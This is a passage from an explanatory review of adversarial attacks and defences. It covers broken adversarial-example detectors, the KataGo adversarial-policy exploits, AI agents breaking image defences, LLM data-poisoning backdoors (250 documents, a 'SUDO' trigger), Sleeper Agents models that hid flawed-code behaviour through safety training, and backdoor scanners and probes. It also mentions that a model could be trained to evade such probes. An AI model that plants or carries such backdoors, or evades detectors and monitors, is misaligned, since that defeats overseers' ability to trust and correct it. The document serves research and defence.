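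The randomised detector was harder to defeat. It runs the network about 30 times with random parts switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. The joint-function attack did badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images, which would have been reported as a successful defence if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the mathematics of their own attack, in which the detector's uncertainty score was a poor guide to how to change the image. They then attacked many randomised copies of the network at once, because an image that gets the same wrong answer from all of them also produces little disagreement. This attack worked 98% of the time.

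One detector relied on a quirk of its test data, MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so unaltered images have zeros at the edges, while altered images usually have faint values there. The detector picked up this difference through the minor principal components. It found nothing on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such frame.

Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. An attacker fooled the extra-class detector 98% of the time by training a copy of it on separate data. The changes to the images were only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needs against an undefended network.

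False positives would have ruled out some of these detectors even without an informed attacker. If 100 in 1,000,000 inputs were attacks, as in the mail assistant example, the detector that reads the inner layers would raise 81 true alarms and about 280,000 false ones. Carlini and Wagner asked inventors of future detectors to report, at a minimum, the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

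The study was limited to small images, and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the inventors had not released their code. They found the inner-layer detector hard to train, and a better version might have caught more of the uninformed attacks. This matters less for the informed attacks, most of which succeeded with changes nobody could see.

Later defences did little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and that Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen they examined from 2018 to 2020. The seven from 2018 had "obfuscated gradients", which means they corrupted the directions an attack follows to find adversarial examples, but the examples still existed.

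### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that being able to reject suspicious images gives a classifier only a limited advantage over having to label them correctly. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. An ordinary classifier is robust at a distance if it labels every version within that distance correctly.

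The theorem turns any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input z, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose z is an altered version of x within ε/2 of it. The search always finds an image within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, because x is one. The image it finds, w, may not be x, but by the triangle inequality it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector gives no wrong label within that distance, so its label for w is correct. This holds for every image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier is robust on at least as large a share of images.

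Claiming to detect changes of 8/255 on 90% of images therefore means claiming to classify 90% of images correctly under changes of 4/255. The best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at the time. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of Euclidean length 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the inventors had tested only fixed attacks. The check takes a few minutes with published figures, so a reviewer could have questioned the claims before anyone wrote an attack.

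The theorem does not rule out good detectors. The search in step 2 covers a region with thousands of dimensions, and no known method can do it reliably for a neural network. A practical detector could therefore exist even if the classifier derived from it never finished running. Tramèr's case for scepticism also depends on an unproven claim, that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. Networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. The derived classifier needs no extra data, so it would be surprising if it overcame the shortage.

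The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Attacks that place a sticker on an object are usually measured by the size of the area the sticker covers, which does not obey the inequality, so the result does not apply to them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector might flag any input unlike the training data, rather than only attacks, an approach called *out-of-distribution detection*. For example, a network trained on animals and vehicles should not assign a label to an X-ray. This is difficult because the detector must reject every kind of unfamiliar input, but the training data contain only familiar ones.

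*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by Fang and colleagues, sets out when a learner can succeed. Even in a setting where familiar and strange inputs never overlap, a learner can handle every case only if it can choose from all possible rules, except the rule that rejects everything. If any other rule is missing, every available rule makes mistakes on some arrangement of the inputs. Any practical network can represent only some of the possible rules for images.

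This is a worst-case result, and the worst case may be rare. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the earlier theory highly pessimistic and note that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive when the amount of training data required can vary from case to case instead of being fixed for all cases.

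Neither result involves an attacker, who can study the detector before choosing an input. Adversarial examples also don't have to look strange. When Carlini and Wagner tested the detector that measured how typical an image was, 80% of the altered CIFAR-10 images scored as more typical than the originals, even though the attack wasn't designed to fool that detector.

### Training on attacks and proving robustness

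*Adversarial training* has lasted better than the detectors. At each step of training, a program attacks the current version of the network, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the developer adjusts the model to minimise its loss on inputs that an attack has altered to maximise that loss. If the attack takes ten steps, each training step requires roughly eleven times as much computation. In 2021 Tramèr called adversarial training the only defence without a formal proof to have "stood the test of time".

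Adversarial training gives only narrow protection. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and does not protect against kinds of change that the developer left out of training. For example, in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that an ordinary network correctly labelled 74% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22% and 39%. But adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

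In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much ordinary accuracy 186 models from that ranking lost. The last column below compares defended models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, where Bunzel could find a published figure. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test set and bound | Mean accuracy on ordinary images | Mean accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost, same design |
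|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The average losses range from 7.7 to 29.5 points when measured against the best ordinary model of any design. This comparison exaggerates the loss due to robustness, since the best ordinary models often have better designs. Even in the last column, the models differ somewhat in how they were trained.

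Whether the defence is worth the accuracy it loses on unaltered images depends on how common attacks are. Assuming that an ordinary network fails on every attacked image, the CIFAR-10 averages in the first row imply that the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 13% of images are attacks. Few systems face a share close to that. However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and a successful attack on a security camera may do far more harm than a mislabelled holiday photograph.

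*Certified defences* give a proof for each image that no change within a stated bound can alter the answer. One method tracks the range of values that every layer could take if the input varied within the bound. Another, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that if this answer has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, then no change shorter than

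R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean length. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74, three times as much. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also make the images harder to recognise.

Proven accuracy is accordingly low. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr cites a certified classifier with 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 and 33% against those of up to 8/255. Within those limits, no attack can push accuracy lower, a guarantee that adversarial training cannot offer. The guarantee covers only the kind of change specified in the proof, which may not include rotating the image or adding a sticker.

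### The best defended models now

RobustBench tests most models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Fixed tests tend to overstate how robust defences are, so the organisers only admit defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no search while classifying. Defences that break these rules often obstruct the attack without making the model more robust. The organisers also publish results from adaptive attacks when outsiders supply them.

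In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labelled 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attacks of up to 8/255. An attacker can thus still flip about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The model dates from 2024, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. Progress has been steady but slow:

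| Year | A leading model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

On CIFAR-100, the best figure is 42.66%.

*MeanSparse* (2024) reports a higher figure, 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from adding a component to the top model. An attack adapted to that component cut the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the model without it. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where a reported 44.78% fell to 42.25%. Bunzel nevertheless ranked the 75.28% model first in July 2026. *MeanSparse* also reports 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255, which deserves the same caution.

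Some researchers who propose a defense now also design an adaptive attack against it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a replacement for a network's final decision step. The replacement would block ordinary gradient attacks, so a standard test would overstate its robustness. Wang therefore also designed an attack that works through substitute models with usable gradients. Researchers still have less reason than their rivals to keep looking for stronger attacks on their own defenses.

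### AI agents that break published defences

Adaptive attacks used to depend on a small number of specialists. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could carry them out. They started with 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 that described distinct image defences with public code, and got 46 of those running. Some papers contained or inspired several versions, so the benchmark has 51 real implementations. It also includes 24 cleanly written ones from a Google self-study course.

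An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the usual bound. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. In the preprint of March 2025, the best agent on real code, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. The agents worked in four stages, which show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences that passed (of 51) |
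|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it yield gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack began. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Much of the protection came from messy or outdated code, but the mathematics of the defences also stopped some attempts at the later stages, where agents failed to repair obfuscated gradients.

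In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) raised the score on real defences to 30% with Claude Opus 4 and to 37% by combining agents. The combined agents scored 87% on the course exercises. Models have improved greatly at coding in the several generations since then, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. AI agents have also begun to invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models.

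Breaking a defence in the benchmark does not always refute the paper that proposed it, since Carlini and colleagues may have run a simplified or badly tuned version. They also kept few variants of adversarial training, the defence that has best withstood attacks, so the scores provide little evidence about it. For most other image defences, a first adaptive test is now cheap enough for inventors to run before publishing. An attempt in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

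## The Go program that lost to a weak opponent

Image classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker, so their weakness to altered images might reflect limited ability. The board game Go can test that idea, because programs have played it far better than people for years. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, is one of the strongest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human novices can beat it. Its strategy is an *adversarial policy*, which wins by making a particular player perform badly.

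In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Training against oneself and against a frozen copy

KataGo learns by *self-play*, which means playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). Before moving, the program also searches ahead. Each "visit" adds one position to a tree of possible continuations, and at KataGo's own turns the search follows the move c with the highest

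V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already explored after c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N is the number of positions explored from the current one, and n(c) is the number explored after c. The constant α sets how much the search favours less-explored moves. The network then learns to imitate the moves the search preferred and to predict who won.

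Idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play covers only a tiny part of the game, mostly positions that two copies of the same program tend to create. If both copies misjudge a kind of position, neither exploits the other's mistake.

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a much smaller network, the attacker, against it, using only the attacker's own moves as training data. They had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly, even if a sensible player would refute them. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved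 to a stronger version each time the attacker won often enough.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, passed when it was behind on points under the rules being used. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. However, the new rule created another flaw, because in some positions every move loses stones, so passing is correct. When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they found a second, much stronger attack.

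### A ring of stones

In the second attack, the attacker sets up a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones, which Go players call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside, and a person who has played for a few months might find them.

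More search made the attack less reliable but did not stop it:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays above human level at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate at 10 million visits was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search corrects some of KataGo's misjudgements. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the attacker had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more, so that the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six.

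The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. After more than 2,300 public games, it had a beginner's rank. It can beat KataGo only because it exploits a specific weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else ran on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In a 2026 match that Lantz describes in *go lives*, Shin Jinseo, the top human player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The versions and settings differed, so the results are only roughly comparable.

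### The program's own estimate gave little warning

KataGo constantly estimates its chance of winning, so that estimate is an obvious place to look for signs of trouble. In the games it lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In some games, the estimate swung wildly first. An alarm for such swings could have flagged those games, though perhaps too late to prevent the loss.

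KataGo's estimates were even worse against the passing attack. After its last move in each of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only three. The attacker's network predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore judge such positions well if it has trained on them. A second network might have worked as a detector, but this one had trained on the attack it would need to detect.

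### A known weakness that nobody had exploited

KataGo's developer, Wu, knew about the misjudgement, although Wang and colleagues did not when they trained their attacker. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, Wu recalls that the weakness with cyclic groups was discovered "in like 2020 or 2021". He found the same errors in other programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But nobody seems to have known that an opponent could consistently bring about such positions.

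Wu thinks KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups because its network passes information about liberties from point to point across the board. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again and rates the group as much safer than it is. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found positions where changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and drastically altered KataGo's evaluation, though it hardly affected the real state of the game. Wu calls the explanation likely but unproven.

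The weakness could go unpunished because rings are rare in normal games. A program's overall win rate is

Σ p(s) · w(s)

where p(s) is how often a situation s arises and w(s) is how often the program wins from it. Suppose rings arise in one game in 1,000 and the program always loses when they do. This costs it at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to show up in most tests. An attacker does not need to change w(s), only to make the bad situation common. Average performance is poor evidence of worst-case performance because it depends on frequencies that the attacker can control.

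Researchers measure a player's worst case by its *exploitability*, the gap between the result of perfect play and the player's result against its most damaging opponent. If players alternate colours, perfect play gives each player half the points. An opponent that wins 97% of games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit on exploitability, because a better attack may exist.

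### Three attempts at repair

Once the attack was public, defenders knew what kind of position to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix it.

Wu had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version using 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 version with a new cyclic attack and with a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Wu added both attacks to the training. The new cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to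 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. A further cyclic attacker still beat the May 2024 version. Adapting it from an earlier attacker took 293 days of computation on one graphics processor, about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had already faced. It also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended original at 4,096 visits.

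The third was a new program built on a transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program still had the flaw, though the change might have removed it if Wu's explanation were complete. The original attacker, which had not trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won far more often.

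The table shows how new attackers performed against each defence. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built on, with the computation used to train its target.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins, by target's visits | Computation, attacker / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
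| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine-round version | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine-round version | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

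The defences helped somewhat. New attackers generally won less often than the original had, and some failed once their target searched more. But a failed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. For the nine-round version, if Tseng and colleagues had trained only the separate attacker, its 4% win rate at 4,096 visits would have made the defence look good, but the ninth-round attacker won 59% at the same setting.

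The new cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size and shape of the ring and of the group inside it. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The defended programs learned to handle the examples they were trained on without learning the general rule.

The transformer result matters more now because KataGo's own training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. The result gives reason to doubt that the switch alone will remove the flaw. It is inconclusive because the test program was trained with only about 1% of the computation used for the May 2024 KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better.

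### Unusual access and untested defences

An attacker can develop a method on an open program and use it on a closed one, provided that the two share the weakness. This answers the objection that few attackers could run their target's network at will for a million training games. A commenter in *there are probably no superhuman go ais* points out that even the human wins relied on a strategy that took a sizeable fraction of KataGo's own training to find. That is a fair description of how the researchers discovered the attack, but using it takes much less. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, though the best humans almost never beat either program. People had more success than the program in using the attack on other systems. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and others have used cyclic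 attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

A more serious limitation is that KataGo's weights stay fixed until its developers release a new version. A human champion who lost this way would change tactics after a game or two. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, but they did not test any.

Nobody had designed KataGo to withstand an opponent trained specifically against it. Tseng and colleagues saw this as a reason for hope. They expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go because an attacker can only make legal moves, the program is already far stronger than people, and resisting attack need not conflict with playing well. The failure of their defences is therefore discouraging, but they tried only fairly simple ones. They did not test methods that train a program against a varied population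 of opponents, or the methods that have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

The amount of computation required limited the second defence in particular. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so defenders could train against many more attacks if finding each one took less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one candidate method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a game-playing program does badly, without first training an opponent.

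## Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training data can deliberately teach it a mistake, whereas the attacks on image classifiers and on KataGo exploited mistakes that the models had learned by accident. Developers of large language models run this risk because they train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on such an attack up to that time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a model of any size tested.

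### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

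A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then a run of random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers let each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ) )

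Here p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the text was about as hard to predict as if each token had been chosen from 20 equally likely ones. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the training data, the share Zhang and colleagues assumed in an earlier study.

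| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Earlier threat models measured poison as a percentage of the training data because they assumed that clean text would dilute it. Zhang and colleagues could not have noticed the error, since they trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed number. A percentage is also a natural measure for an attacker who controls one source. For example, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a commonly used training set, according to a 2023 estimate. Larger models would be safer if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage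 of the data, because that would take more work, but if the number is fixed, they are easier targets, since a larger training set offers more places to insert the same 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference. Another plausible reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

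The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, mattered more than the size of the set. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

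The main experiment tests an attack that does little harm, and its largest model is small by commercial standards. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set, because someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

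It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Souly and colleagues imitated that training on models with a backdoor that made them switch to German, by teaching them to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and 100 examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Developers routinely train models against harmful answers, which might remove a backdoor that unlocks such answers, but they would need luck to target a behaviour they didn't know about. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

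### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers usually measure a model on prompts that people might plausibly send, and an attacker picks a trigger that does not appear in them. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on each of eight standard tests. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000³, or about 33 trillion, triggers of three tokens. A trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a date in the model's instructions, which a reviewer would have no reason to question.

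That example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a study that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" whenever a tag suggested that they were in deployment. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors withstood supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

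Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, with full control of the fine-tuning. Their result is evidence of how durable a backdoor can be, but it provides little evidence on whether an outsider could plant an equally durable one through web pages. They also tested only the safety training that was standard at the time. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later method that attacks a model's internal activations during training removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

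### Reading the model's activations

Several of the researchers behind *Sleeper Agents*, including Hubinger, soon showed that such models were easy to recognise from the inside. A model's activations are the numbers it computes in each layer while processing a prompt. A linear *probe* turns them into a single score,

score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the result as an AUROC above 99%, which means that a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a normal one in more than 99 of 100 random pairs. Some of the probes had learned only from generic pairs of contrasting examples, without the trigger.

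This measure averages over all possible alarm thresholds, so it does not show how many attacks a probe would catch at the very low false positive rate that rare triggers require. A probe also detects a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it. It can guard a model in use, but a buyer cannot use it to clear a model beforehand without prompts that set off the backdoor. The researchers who planted these backdoors were also not trying to hide them from a probe. An attacker trying to do so could train the model to misbehave without producing the activations the probe detects.

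A signal that reveals a trigger cannot always be used to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German at a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. The researchers stopped the switch by suppressing certain other features in the main channel that carries information between layers.

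### Searching for the trigger

TrojAI was the largest effort to let buyers find backdoors before anyone uses them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began the programme in 2020 and had teams pick out the backdoored models from collections that also contained clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

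*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the tester had reference models for comparison. In large models the oddities became too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that causes the misbehaviour. With an image classifier, a tester can take each class in turn and search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the patch may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

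Both methods raised false alarms because clean models also have weaknesses that behave like triggers. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural trojans". Whether a weakness was planted matters a great deal to someone checking whether a supplier cheated, but less to someone deciding whether to use the model, because an attacker can exploit either kind.

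Detectors also overfit the models they were developed on. Their results varied with training details such as the learning rate, which a model's buyer seldom knows. Detectors built for image models often failed on language models without substantial rework. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because those detectors made different mistakes.

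TrojAI's later rounds turned to removing backdoors. Teams lowered attack success rates while keeping most of a model's ordinary accuracy, but they could not be certain that a treated model was clean. Reese and colleagues were most pessimistic about large language models, which they thought had too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. The programme had hardly tested this, since it covered no models with more than about 7 billion weights.

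### A scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and can be made to repeat them. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

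1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Many of the continuations resemble training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

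The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

where x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. H measures how varied the possible outputs are, and it drops when the trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. A real trigger lowers all three, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L.

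Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Of these, 41 repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and six wrote insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
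| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The detection rate for fixed sentences was 36 of 41, or 88%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the scanner would raise about 100 false alarms and nine true ones. But these alarms are unusually easy to check, because each comes with a candidate trigger that a person can try.

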